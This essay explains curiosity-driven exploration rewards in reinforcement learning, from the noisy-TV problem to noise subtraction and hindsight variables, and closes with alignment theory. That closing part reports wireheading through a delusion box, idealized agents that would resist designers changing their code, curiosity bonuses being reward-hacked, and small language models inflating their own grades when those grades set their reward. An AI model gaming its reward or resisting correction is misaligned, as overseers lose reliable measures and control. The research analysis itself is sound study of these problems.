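An encoder that never collapses can still encode the noise from a noisy TV, and BYOL-Explore, which rewards plain prediction error, has no mechanism to stop that noise from earning reward. A designer can keep the encoder and instead reward the agent only for the part of the error that more learning would remove. The agent never observes this part separately, so it has to estimate it, for example from how fast the error falls, how much new data changes the model, or how much the predictions of several models differ.

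### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber's proposal of November 1991 was to reward learning progress. Bhaskara and Wang give a simple version, which compares the error on the same transition before and after one training step:

reward = error before the update − error after the update

In the lamp-and-coin world, with a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the lamp's squared error by 0.64. The agent earns 0.36 for the first press of the switch and 0.23 for the second, and its total approaches but never exceeds 1.00 as it keeps pressing.

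The coin should earn nothing, since no update improves the prediction of the next flip. But an update also moves the prediction towards the side that has just come up, so the error on that same flip falls by 36% too:

| Earlier updates | Lamp | Coin, both errors on the same flip | Coin, second error on a new flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
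| 10 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The one-step reward for the coin never fades, because the model keeps memorizing the latest flip and overwriting the one before. If the agent measures the second error on a new flip, the average reward is slightly negative at first and then zero, which is the right reward for a coin.

Comparing the prediction errors on two flips is noisy, though, so the agent needs averages. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) compared the average error over a recent window with the average over an earlier one, separately for each group of similar situations. Longer windows make the reward steadier but slower to respond.

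Learning progress favours whatever the model learns quickly. If each update cut the lamp's error by 1% instead of 36%, the first press would earn only 0.01. Bhaskara and Wang also object that the one-step reward covers only the current transition, so it doesn't count what the model forgets about other transitions. An agent could earn 1.00 for learning to predict the lamp, forget it while training elsewhere, and earn another 1.00 for learning it again.

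### Paying for changed beliefs

A Bayesian model keeps a probability for every possible rule of the world and updates these probabilities with each observation. Information gain rewards the reduction in its uncertainty. With θ for the unknown rule and H for entropy, Caron and colleagues write it as

reward = H(θ before the transition) − H(θ after the transition)

Suppose the model gives equal probability to two rules, that the lamp follows the switch or that it opposes it. The first press shows which rule is true and earns 1 bit, and every later press earns 0. Flipping a coin earns 0 from the start if the model already gives probability 1 to the coin being fair.

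If the model doesn't know the coin's bias and considers all values equally likely, the reward for the first flip is 0.28 bits. After a hundred flips, half of them heads, the total reward is 2.3 bits, and the next flip adds about 0.007. A surprisal reward would total about 100 bits over the same hundred flips.

Caron and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment. They also mention a 2016 result that visit counts, a simpler method, amount to the information gain of an agent that only models which observations it encounters.

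Exact Bayesian updates are intractable for a large neural network, so practical agents approximate them. VIME gives each of the network's weights a probability distribution and compares these distributions before and after an update. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2021) describes this as extremely computationally demanding because it requires a separate update for every transition.

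Their cheaper version doesn't measure beliefs about the rule at all. It uses a latent variable z, a short list of numbers from which the model reconstructs the next observation. One network guesses the distribution of z from the current situation and the action, and another also sees what followed. The reward is the divergence between the two:

reward = KL( z given the situation, action and outcome ‖ z given the situation and action )

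Training reduces the reconstruction error plus β times this same divergence. For the lamp, the two distributions match once the first network has learned the rule, so the reward fades.

Mazzaglia and colleagues argue that random transitions earn little reward because they carry no new information for the agent's beliefs. This is true of beliefs about the rule, but z describes the next outcome, and each coin flip gives new information about that. The agent is therefore rewarded for a flip only if the model encodes the result in z. Suppose the reconstruction loss is half the squared error. Leaving the coin out adds 0.5 to the total loss per flip, while encoding it completely adds at least 0.69β. With β = 1, training leaves the coin out and the reward is zero, but with β = 0.5, encoding it gives a lower loss, and the agent earns a reward at every flip indefinitely.

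Mazzaglia and colleagues tested random transitions in an image-prediction task and two variants of the control problem in which a car rocks its way up a hill. They report that their agent coped well with the noise and explored further than agents that measure surprise in the model's parameters. Based on the calculation above, I expect this to depend on β.

### Paying for disagreement

Another approximation trains several world models and rewards the variance of their predictions. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed this in 2019. With M models, the formula is

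reward = (1/M) × Σ ‖prediction of model i − average prediction‖²

The models start with different random parameters, so their predictions disagree on anything they haven't learned. As they learn the lamp, they all come to predict its state correctly. On the coin they all settle on predicting 0, so their predictions agree even though they are wrong at every flip.

For instance, two models might start with predictions of +0.5 and −0.5 for both the lamp and the coin, so their disagreement about each is 0.25. If both models train on the same outcomes, each update multiplies that disagreement by 0.64, and the agent earns a total reward of 0.69 from each object. The agent then has no reason to stay with the coin, but it also has no reason to prefer the lamp at the start.

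Models that train on different coin flips never agree completely. With many models and a step size of 0.1, their disagreement about the coin levels off at about 0.11.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the idea on a one-dimensional function that was a smooth wave in one region and fresh random numbers in another. A simple learner chose which region to sample, and its reward was the variance of an ensemble's predictions. The variance declined in both regions, as it should.

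The models' predictions can also converge too early. If every model in the toy world started at 0, their predictions for the lamp would never differ, and the agent would get no reward for it even while the error was still 1.00. Jarrett and colleagues report that ensembles are hard to train with larger networks and often converge too early on the same outputs.

Plan2Explore, a 2020 method, applies disagreement to learned features. Several small models each predict the next features, and the agent uses a separate recurrent world model to plan towards places where it expects the small models to disagree. In tests on control from images, Mazzaglia and colleagues found that their latent reward, which doesn't need the extra models, did as well as Plan2Explore or better.

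They also compared their agent with four other curious agents and one that moved at random, on simulated robots and vehicles with no task. Mountain Car is the rocking car, Half-Cheetah is a two-legged runner, and Ant Maze puts a four-legged robot in a maze of seven aisles. The figures are the approximate percentage of the possible situations that each agent reached, averaged over eight runs:

| Agent | Mountain Car | Half-Cheetah | Ant Maze |
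|---|---|---|---|
| Latent surprise | 90 | 73 | 100 |
| Disagreement | 90 | 60 | 100 |
| The 2017 curiosity module | 90 | 60 | 100 |
| VIME | 90 | 49 | 100, but later |
| RND | 67 | 26 | far below 100 |
| Random actions | 15 | 17 | far below 100 |

The 2017 module, whose reward is plain prediction error on learned features, did as well as disagreement in every world and better than VIME on the runner. These worlds contain little or no randomness, so nearly all the error is reducible and filtering out noise brings no advantage. The table is fair evidence that the newer rewards sacrifice little performance in such worlds, but it doesn't test how they handle noisy TVs.

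### Subtracting the noise

A single model can estimate its own noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' network predicts a mean and a variance for every pixel, and the agent's reward is

reward = average over pixels of [ (outcome − predicted mean)² − η × predicted variance ]

For each pixel, the network trains to minimize

½ × squared error / variance + (λ/2) × ln(variance)

A large predicted variance reduces the penalty for errors, while the second term stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. At the minimum, the predicted variance equals the average squared error divided by λ. With λ = η = 1, the coin's reward therefore fades to zero.

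However, the loss isn't specific to noise, so the predicted variance rises to match any error, including the error on a lamp that the model hasn't learned yet. Suppose the predicted variance starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way to the latest squared error at every step. The first three presses of the lamp give rewards of 1.00, 0.44 and 0.12, and later presses give slightly negative rewards that eventually bring the total back to zero. The coin gives a total reward of about 5.6 before its reward fades. The reward works better if the model learns the lamp before the variance estimate catches up.

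In the grid worlds, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which makes the best-fitting variance ten times the error, and they raised negative rewards to zero. In the video games they used λ = 1 and η = 2 and left negative rewards unchanged, so a coin whose variance the model had fully learned would give the agent a reward of about −1 per flip. Both settings guard strongly against noise, but they also discourage the agent from things it is slow to learn.

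The network eventually gave equal rewards for the predictable and unpredictable pairs of handwritten digits. When Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders included an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs, the agent scored higher than agents using RND, inverse-dynamics features or plain pixel error. Without that action, RND and inverse-dynamics features did better. The noise estimate kept the agent from getting stuck on random images, but it didn't make up for the disadvantages of predicting pixels.

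The Atari game Bank Heist contains an unintended trap for curious agents. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, robs banks and drops dynamite on pursuing police cars. The banks appear in new random places each time the car leaves and re-enters a maze, and the dynamite explodes at unpredictable times. A curious agent with inverse-dynamics features learned to drive in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite. Its score rose because new banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it covered far less of the maze than before.

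Mavor-Parker and colleagues then added the noise estimate to the same features. The agent covered more of the maze but scored lower. This result is the best evidence that noise subtraction also works on learned features.

They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation of noise from ignorance, and that variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, which are the inputs a curious agent seeks out.

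### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues' method, Curiosity in Hindsight, avoids estimating the noise. It starts from the fact that any random transition can be written as a fixed function with one more input:

next situation = f(current situation, action, z)

Here z stands for everything random, such as how the coin landed. The agent can infer z only after seeing the outcome. If its model of f is right, the model can then reproduce the outcome exactly. A player who loses the bet on the hidden die can infer that the die didn't show a six, and the loss then follows from the rules. A player who didn't know the rules couldn't explain the loss even afterwards.

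A step runs as follows:

1. The agent acts and observes the outcome.
2. A generator network sees the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces z, a list of 256 numbers.
3. The world model reconstructs the outcome from the situation, the action and z.
4. The agent receives the remaining error as its reward.

When z contains the coin, the world model no longer makes errors on the coin, so the coin produces no reward. The lamp keeps producing a reward until the model has learned how the lamp depends on the switch, provided z doesn't also contain the lamp.

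The generator sees the outcome, and nothing so far prevents it from copying that outcome into z. The world model then copies z into its prediction, so the error is always zero, whether or not the agent understands the outcome. This causes false boredom in a new way, even with a perfect encoder.

Jarrett and colleagues block it by requiring z to be independent of the situation and the action. The generator and the world model train together to minimize

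(1/λ) × ‖outcome − reconstruction‖² + ln [ p(z | situation, action) / p(z) ]

On average, the second term is zero if z says nothing about the situation or the action, and positive otherwise. A copy of the lamp reveals the press, so it costs ln 2, or about 0.69, when the agent presses each side half the time. The coin reveals nothing about the press and costs nothing:

| Contents of z | Error before the model knows the lamp | Error afterwards | Independence penalty |
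|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| the coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the coin and the lamp | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

Once the model can predict the lamp, the best choice is to put only the coin in z. Before that, with λ = 1, copying the lamp into z gives a loss of 0.69 and leaving it unpredicted gives a loss of 1, so training can favour copying for a while. A larger λ would prevent this, but Jarrett and colleagues' proof that the reward never underestimates the model's divergence from the world requires λ to be small enough. They also prove, in the same theorem, that the reward vanishes when the model and the generator are both perfect.

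The agent can't compute the independence penalty exactly either, so it uses another network to estimate it. The network receives a situation and an action and tries to pick out the matching z from a batch of 32. If it does better than chance, z must contain information about the situation and action. The estimate of that information can't exceed ln 32, about 3.5, and a weak network may not detect it at all.

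Even an independent z can absorb something worth learning. Suppose z records whether the lamp agreed with the press. On its own, z reveals nothing about the press, but z and the press together determine the lamp's state. If the lamp's rule then reversed everywhere at once, the model could reconstruct the new outcomes without error, and the agent would get no reward for discovering the change. Jarrett and colleagues see a related effect as an advantage, since z can also absorb patterns that the world model is too small to learn, and the agent then treats them as noise.

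### Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions

Jarrett and colleagues built the idea into BYOL-Hindsight, their variant of BYOL-Explore. They tested it in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, where the game randomly repeats the agent's previous action. In 2018, these repeats had kept a forward-model agent moving between two rooms.

BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost at once when curiosity was its only reward, and adding the game score helped only slightly. BYOL-Hindsight explored most of the rooms with or without the score. Sticky actions cut the number of rooms it discovered by about 25% and its score by about 75% compared with the ordinary game. The reward can't make the game easier to play, and an agent that loses control of its movements dies more often in the early rooms. In the ordinary game, BYOL-Hindsight discovered as many rooms as BYOL-Explore, so its extra components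 did not visibly hinder exploration.

The averages cover three runs. Jarrett and colleagues describe the result with sticky actions as unprecedented, which seems a little strong, because RND agents had already found more than half of the first level's rooms with sticky actions and curiosity as their only reward. The comparison with BYOL-Explore is more convincing, because the two agents are nearly identical apart from the hindsight variable.

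In a small maze used to test several kinds of noise, the agent sees only a five-by-five patch around itself and has to pass four blocks on its way through. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the second, while BYOL-Hindsight and RND explored the whole maze. When waiting filled the agent's view with random pixels, BYOL-Explore waited endlessly and RND also did badly, but BYOL-Hindsight explored as well as it did without noise.

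Their results in Bank Heist are harder to interpret. BYOL-Hindsight scored far higher than BYOL-Explore, and Jarrett and colleagues take the score as a measure of exploration. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that their agent scored higher when it fell into the trap than when it avoided it. The agents differ too much to tell whether BYOL-Hindsight's score reflects exploration or the trap. Coverage of the maze would have been a better measure of exploration.

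To test whether z copied the outcomes, Jarrett and colleagues trained separate predictors in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions. Predictions from z alone were the worst, those from the situation and the action were better, and those from all three were the best. They conclude that some information leaks into z and that the penalty removes much of it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the room number alone determines most of the picture, so even a small leak could be enough to predict much of the outcome.

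A test on images gave clearer results. The researchers added a strip of random grey patches to each frame, whose distribution depended on the action. A network given only z reconstructed both the game and the strip poorly. When also given the action, it reconstructed the strip well but the game still poorly, as expected if z held mostly noise.

### Subtracting the error that will remain

Bhaskara and Wang's Curiosity-Critic subtracts an estimate of the final error instead of the variance. They start with an ideal reward, which is an update's total improvement across all the transitions the agent has visited. Computing it would mean testing the model on the agent's whole history at every step.

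Without discounting, the sum simplifies. A transition's error after one update is its error before the next, so all the intermediate values cancel. Each visit then contributes its error at the time minus the error that the fully trained model will have on the same transition:

reward = current error − expected error after training is complete

For a lamp the model can learn completely, the second term is 0 and the reward equals the plain error. For the coin, both terms are about 1, so the reward is close to 0. If the designer assumes the final error is always 0, the formula reduces to plain prediction error. If the designer instead uses the error after one more update, the reward becomes one-step progress.

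The final error isn't known yet, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic receives the situation and the action and learns to predict the world model's error just after each update. Bhaskara and Wang expected the critic to learn before the world model, because predicting how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting the thing itself. In their grid, where half the cells had fixed patterns and half had random ones, the critic's average estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true value, 7.07, after 400 of 35,000 steps.

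They compared several intrinsic rewards with random movement, over five runs each. The table gives the world model's final error on the fixed patterns and the share of late steps that each agent spent in the fixed half:

| Reward | Final error | Late steps in the fixed half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32% |
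| None, random movement | 2.35 | 43% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 71% |
| Error minus the true final error | 1.74 | 95% |

The agent with the critic also learned fastest. Its error fell below 3.0 at step 13,400, compared with step 21,700 for RND on the position and 34,400 for one-step progress. Random movement does well here because the grid has no walls and the fixed half begins next to the starting cell. Bhaskara and Wang expect it to do much worse in a maze.

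Time in the fixed half doesn't fully explain the errors. The agent with visit counts spent more time there than the random agent and still ended with more than twice the error. A version of the critic that keeps a separate number for each cell reached an error of 1.91 with only 32% of its late steps in that half. The order of the visits may matter as much as their number, because the world model trains on one cell at a time, and training on one cell can undo what it has learned about another.

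The critic's estimate of the error that can't be learnt away is too low, because it trains on the error after an update on the same outcome, when the model has already memorized some of that outcome. In the toy world, the coin's average error is 1.11 before an update and 0.71 after it. The critic would settle at 0.71, and the agent would receive 0.40 per flip, the same average reward that one-step progress gives. Smaller updates shrink this bias, and the accurate estimates in the grid suggest that it was small there. The critic's advantage over one-step progress presumably comes from a steadier reward and from generalizing between cells.

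The grid's noise is also unusually regular. The best prediction always misses the random pattern by the same distance, so subtracting a good estimate of the error cancels it exactly at every visit. With a coin that shows +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, the error varies. The best prediction is 0.8, which misses by 0.2 on most flips and by 1.8 on the others, for an average of 0.36. Subtracting 0.36 gives a reward that averages zero. But Bhaskara and Wang raise negative rewards to zero, so the rare flips earn 1.44 each and the common ones earn nothing. The agent then earns 0.14 per flip on average, forever, even with a perfect critic.

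### The same rewards on a bad encoder

Bhaskara and Wang used no encoder in their experiment, because they wanted to compare rewards without differences in representation. They point out that the critic can use errors measured on learned features, and the other rewards can too. The encoder's faults then affect all of them.

All of these rewards disappear if the encoder collapses to a constant output. The prediction error can't fall any further, a Bayesian model soon becomes certain, and the members of an ensemble agree. There is also no error from which to subtract an estimate of noise or final error, and nothing left for a hindsight variable to explain. Partial collapse has the same effect on whatever the encoder has dropped. If several models share an encoder that leaves out the lamp, they will agree about everything it passes on, even though they have learnt nothing about the lamp.

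An encoder can produce false progress while it collapses. Suppose the world model learns nothing and always predicts 0, while the encoder shrinks the lamp's signal from 1 to 0. The squared error then falls from 1 to 0, so an agent rewarded for the fall in its error earns a total of 1.00, the same as if it had learnt the lamp completely.

A reward that subtracts an estimate of the remaining error can be too high when the encoder's features grow. If the critic has learned that the coin's error will remain at 1 and the encoder then doubles the signal, the error rises to 4. The agent receives a reward of 3 per flip until the critic learns the new error, although nothing about the coin has changed.

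Drift affects the rewards differently. In the earlier example with two lamps and one feature, the encoder kept rotating the mixture, and the model was always a little behind. At 10 degrees per update, the average rewards in the long run are:

| Reward | Per step |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.47 |
| One-step progress | 0.17 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 0.17 |
| Progress between long averages | 0 |
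| Disagreement, all models trained on the same data | 0 |
| Error minus predicted variance, λ = η = 1 | 0 |

One-step progress and the critic both compare the model before and after an update, so they reward the agent when the model catches up with an encoder that will have changed again by the next step. Comparing long averages of the error shows no progress, because the error stays level. The members of an ensemble trained on the same data all fall behind the encoder together, and a variance estimate treats the encoder's drift as noise.

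The agent can avoid some of the false progress by keeping a frozen copy of the encoder for the length of a comparison and using it to measure both the earlier and the later model's error. In the example of the shrinking signal, the model hasn't changed, so the measured progress would be zero. The world model also has to train on the frozen copy's features until the comparison ends, because adapting to the encoder's new features would raise its measured error. If the encoder had already dropped a lamp when the agent made the copy, the copy will omit the lamp too.

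## What alignment theory says about agents that seek their own errors

A curious agent with a bad encoder can stop earning reward for a lamp it doesn't understand, or earn reward forever from a coin. In both cases the reward no longer measures what the agent learns. Alignment theory, which studies whether AI systems pursue what their designers intended, has a related concept called wireheading, in which an AI system manipulates the measurement of its success instead of doing the task. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the term to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves and ignored food. They count wireheading as a special case of reward hacking.

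### The delusion box

Theorists first studied the problem in idealized agents. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes agents modelled on AIXI, a mathematical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable world consistent with its experience, gives simpler worlds more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected score.

Ring and Orseau placed a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. Each action now has two parts: an ordinary act, such as pressing a switch, and a program for the box. The inner world responds to the act, and the box applies the program to that response before the agent observes it:

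observation = program(response of the inner world)

At first the program passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists, then ask what four kinds of agent would do with it.

A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it starts doing this no later than when the probability it assigns to the box existing passes 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.67. A goal-seeking agent, which scores once for observing that its goal has been achieved, programs the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success.

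A prediction-seeking agent scores a point for every observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to show something simple and blocks out the real world, where it would make mistakes.

Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, has no lasting use for the box. Ring and Orseau measure its knowledge by the total weight of the worlds that its observations haven't ruled out. The agent scores higher when this weight is lower at some distant step.

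### Why false knowledge earns nothing

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to eight deterministic worlds, which differ in whether each of three switches turns its lamp on or off. Trying each switch rules out half of the remaining worlds, so after all three the remaining weight has fallen from 1 to 1/8. If the agent instead programs the box to show a lit lamp every time, the observation is the same in all eight worlds, so the weight stays at 1. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the AI alignment institute MIRI, Orseau explains that an agent can't introduce new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would introduce.

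Ring and Orseau call this an argument rather than a proof. They conclude only that an agent that plans with full knowledge of the true world won't use the box all the time. They expect an agent that still has to learn about the world to end up behaving the same way.

The argument also depends on unlimited computing power. A program of a few lines can produce numbers that look random. The idealized agent would predict every number because it knows the program, but a neural network usually couldn't. A real agent rewarded for surprise could therefore program the box to produce such numbers and earn a reward at every step, even though it wrote the program itself.

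The agent's memory must be reliable too. An agent that could erase what it knows about the three switches could learn about them repeatedly. The delusion box alters only what the agent observes, but Orseau says in the interview that he and Ring also studied worlds that can change an agent's memory. He says such changes seem hard for the agent to notice.

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Losing its code is then almost the only threat to a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box, and under simple conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. They show why a knowledge-seeking agent must do more than survive by considering a related agent that is rewarded whenever an observation differs from its prediction, which is close to the curiosity reward of 1991. This agent has to stay intact to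 be surprised, but it also has to interact with the world because staying intact doesn't by itself produce surprises.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Its argument supports only the weaker claim that such an agent would pursue what its formula describes, which doesn't mean people would like the results. The agent also has a reason to stop anyone, possibly including its designers, from changing its code.

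### Worlds with chance

The 2011 agent resists the delusion box, but it works only in deterministic worlds. Orseau says in the interview that it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) changed the score to fix this in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*. Their agent, KL-KSA, maximizes information gain about which computable world it is in, including worlds with chance events. They show that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take.

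*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares this agent with an entropy-seeking one, whose score is the surprisal of each observation under its overall beliefs. In deterministic worlds the two scores coincide, because an observation can surprise the agent only if it rules out some of the worlds the agent had considered possible. With chance in the world, they separate. The difference shows up in the expected score for a single observation:

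| What the agent observes | Prediction-seeking (chance of being right) | Entropy-seeking (bits) | Information-seeking (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a constant picture from the delusion box | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a lamp whose switch it has never tried | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| the same lamp once it knows the switch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a coin it knows to be fair | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Only the information-seeking agent gets its reward solely from the untried switch. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states that the entropy-seeking agent gets distracted by noise when it should be trying to find out which world it is in. Since that agent is the idealized version of an agent with a surprisal reward, even a perfect reasoner with the same reward would have the noisy-TV problem. The problem therefore doesn't come from small networks or poor training.

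### How far an encoder resembles the box

An encoder is in the same position as the delusion box. It converts observations into what the world model has to predict, and its output can be constant or mostly noise.

But the idealized agent programs its own delusion box to raise its own score, while a curious agent's encoder is trained on a signal separate from the policy's reward. When the encoder is trained to reduce the prediction error, the curious agent is, in Ring and Orseau's terms, a surprise-seeking agent that sees the world through a box controlled by a prediction-seeking agent. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent therefore does not rule out collapse, because the policy does not choose the encoder.

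The rule that knowledge can't be faked also fails for encoders. The idealized agent could predict the result even if it reprogrammed its box at every step, because the program is part of its action. But a curious agent's world model usually has no access to the encoder's parameters, so drifting features can keep causing prediction errors when nothing new is happening in the world.

The idealized agent also has the advantage of keeping beliefs about the inner world while the box hides it, so it can work out what it is missing and switch the box off. If a curious agent's encoder has collapsed, its world model contains only the collapsed features, so the agent can't distinguish a hidden lamp from a world without one.

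The comparison to reward tampering works better when the policy can affect the encoder through the data it collects. An agent that kept visiting a room because its visits made the encoder's features for that room noisier, and so raised later rewards, would be tampering with its own reward measure. Ordinary policy training does little to encourage such long-term behavior. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives a thousand steps after an action is discounted to about 0.00004 of its original value, and an encoder may take many thousands of steps to change. The agent could still develop the same habit without pursuing those later rewards, because the encoder trains mostly on data from whichever room the policy already prefers.

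The delusion box illustrates the failure, a reward computed from altered inputs, but is a poor guide to its cause. Ring and Orseau's remedy is to give the agent a better goal. When the agent uses an encoder, the designer also has to control the encoder's training.

### The television as reward hacking

Idealized agents like these pursue knowledge for its own sake. Most curious agents also have a task, and in *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) ask when a curiosity reward helps with that task and when it interferes. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) describes a learning problem so that the agent's situation includes everything it has observed so far. Learning something therefore changes the agent's situation, just as walking through a door does. The best policy explores and learns as well as possible, given the agent's initial beliefs about which tasks are likely.

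Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a situation into two parts. With s for the physical state, h for the history of observations and h₀ for the empty history at the start,

value(s, h) = value(s, h₀) + [value(s, h) − value(s, h₀)]

The first term is the value of being in state s for an agent that has learned nothing yet. The term in brackets is the value of information, which is how much more extrinsic reward the agent can expect because of what it has seen. Searching an empty part of a maze has positive value of information because it leaves less of the maze to search. An hour of watching random channels adds a lot to the history, but that information has no value if it can't help the agent earn more extrinsic reward.

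On this account, prediction error is a rough proxy for the value of information, and an agent that settles in front of the TV is reward hacking because the proxy is wrong there. The agent's optimization is working, but the designer added a reward that tracks useful information only in some places.

Their remedy extends the safeguard of 1999, which rewards changes in a potential instead of the potential itself. The original potential could depend only on the physical state. Theirs, written φ, can depend on the whole history:

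curiosity reward = γ × φ(history now) − φ(history one step ago)

If γ is 1, the rewards over any stretch of time add up to the final potential minus the initial one. Suppose the potential φ is the world model's accuracy, which can't exceed 1. Even with a weight of 10, the agent can then collect at most 10 points of curiosity reward in its lifetime, so a task that keeps giving reward will soon matter more.

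Lidayan and colleagues prove two guarantees. In meta-learning, where an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm, a reward of this form never changes which algorithm is best, and no other form can guarantee this for every problem. For ordinary agents, if the potential is also bounded and never falls during training, the policy that maximizes the combined reward eventually comes as close as desired to the best policy for the task. This is because a potential that can rise only from 0 to 1 can make at most a hundred jumps of 0.01. The theorem doesn't specify when the last such jump occurs.

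Prediction error doesn't have this form, because it goes up and down. Lidayan and colleagues show how to convert the curiosity reward of 2017 into this form by splitting it into two potentials. The first is a fixed model's error in the current state, much as in random network distillation, so the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on arriving. The second is the highest accuracy that the world model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, which watching TV can't keep raising. The designer may replace the fixed model and the transitions only between episodes.

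Their larger experiments test other bonuses. In Mountain Car, the problem with the rocking car, the agent loses a point for each step until the car reaches the goal. A bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley taught the agent to climb higher early on, but then to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. Turning the same distance into an ordinary potential stopped the hacking but didn't help the agent learn. The version that worked used the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, and it taught agents to reach the goal sooner. The researchers offer only a numerical demonstration of the converted curiosity reward, so it remains unclear how well it would explore a game like Montezuma's Revenge.

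The guarantees are also less useful to an agent without a task. If the extrinsic reward is always zero, every policy is equally good, so preserving the best one does not constrain the agent. The guarantees also do not protect the curiosity reward from its encoder. If the agent measures accuracy on an encoder's features and the encoder collapses, accuracy jumps to its maximum. The best policy for the task is still preserved, but the agent receives one last curiosity reward, after which nothing it learns can raise the potential.

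### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting's study, from the UK AI Security Institute, tests what happens when a model has direct control over its reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions:

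- In the control condition, an external measure of accuracy was the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy:

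| Task | Inflation when the grade is the reward | Inflation when the grade has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | about 0.92 | about 0.55 |
| Film reviews | about 0.20 | near zero or negative |

The honest condition makes this a good experiment because its models produced grades in exactly the same way, and any inflation they showed can't come from the reward. For summaries, the honest condition accounts for 0.55 of the 0.92 inflation, which leaves about 0.37 to explain by control of the reward. Even the 0.55 may not be pure overconfidence. The study scores summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words they share with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score.

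Africa and Ting also prove that manipulation beats any attempt at the task if two assumptions hold. The manipulative action must always bring the maximum reward of 1, and no honest action can bring more than some lower amount on average. The manipulative action is then better by at least the difference between the two, however strongly the agent discounts the future. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, but a model that sets its own reward does meet them.

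Mistral still answered about 75% of the arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as two sources of reward. That seems doubtful, because the selfgrade condition gives no reward for a correct answer. More likely, the model could already solve most of these problems, and training put no pressure on it to lose that ability.

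The models needed no plan to deceive anyone, which is the most useful lesson for curious agents. Training made high grades more likely because they came with high rewards. An encoder would come under the same kind of pressure if a designer let the reward's gradient reach it. Most curious agents block that gradient, which puts them closer to the honest condition.

These models are small and have an unusually easy way to cheat. Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models, which could inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

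### Would a curious AI keep people around?

When Elon Musk announced his company xAI in July 2023, he proposed curiosity as the goal of a superintelligent system, not just a means of exploring. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the planets, moons and asteroids together are probably less interesting than people. On this view, a maximally curious AI would have a reason to keep people. According to NBC San Diego, Musk prefers this to programming morality into an AI, which he thinks requires too many judgement calls.

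Other supporters of the idea argue that an agent that wants to keep learning quickly has a reason to preserve complex systems that it can't yet predict. Living things fit that description better than rocks do, and intelligent ones fit it best. Some of these supporters admit that this wouldn't be enough to make an AI safe, because it might experiment on us out of curiosity or destroy us before it learns that we are interesting.

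The agents in this literature give the claim a little support. Haber and colleagues' curious agent sought out the hard-to-predict objects in its room and then pushed them around.

Whether a curious agent would value people depends largely on which reward "curious" refers to. An agent that seeks prediction error could value people because they are unpredictable, but it would value a television showing static for the same reason. An agent that seeks information gain would ignore the static, but it would lose interest in any one person or society as it learned to predict them. Neither reward depends on whether people are well or free, or whether more than a few are alive.

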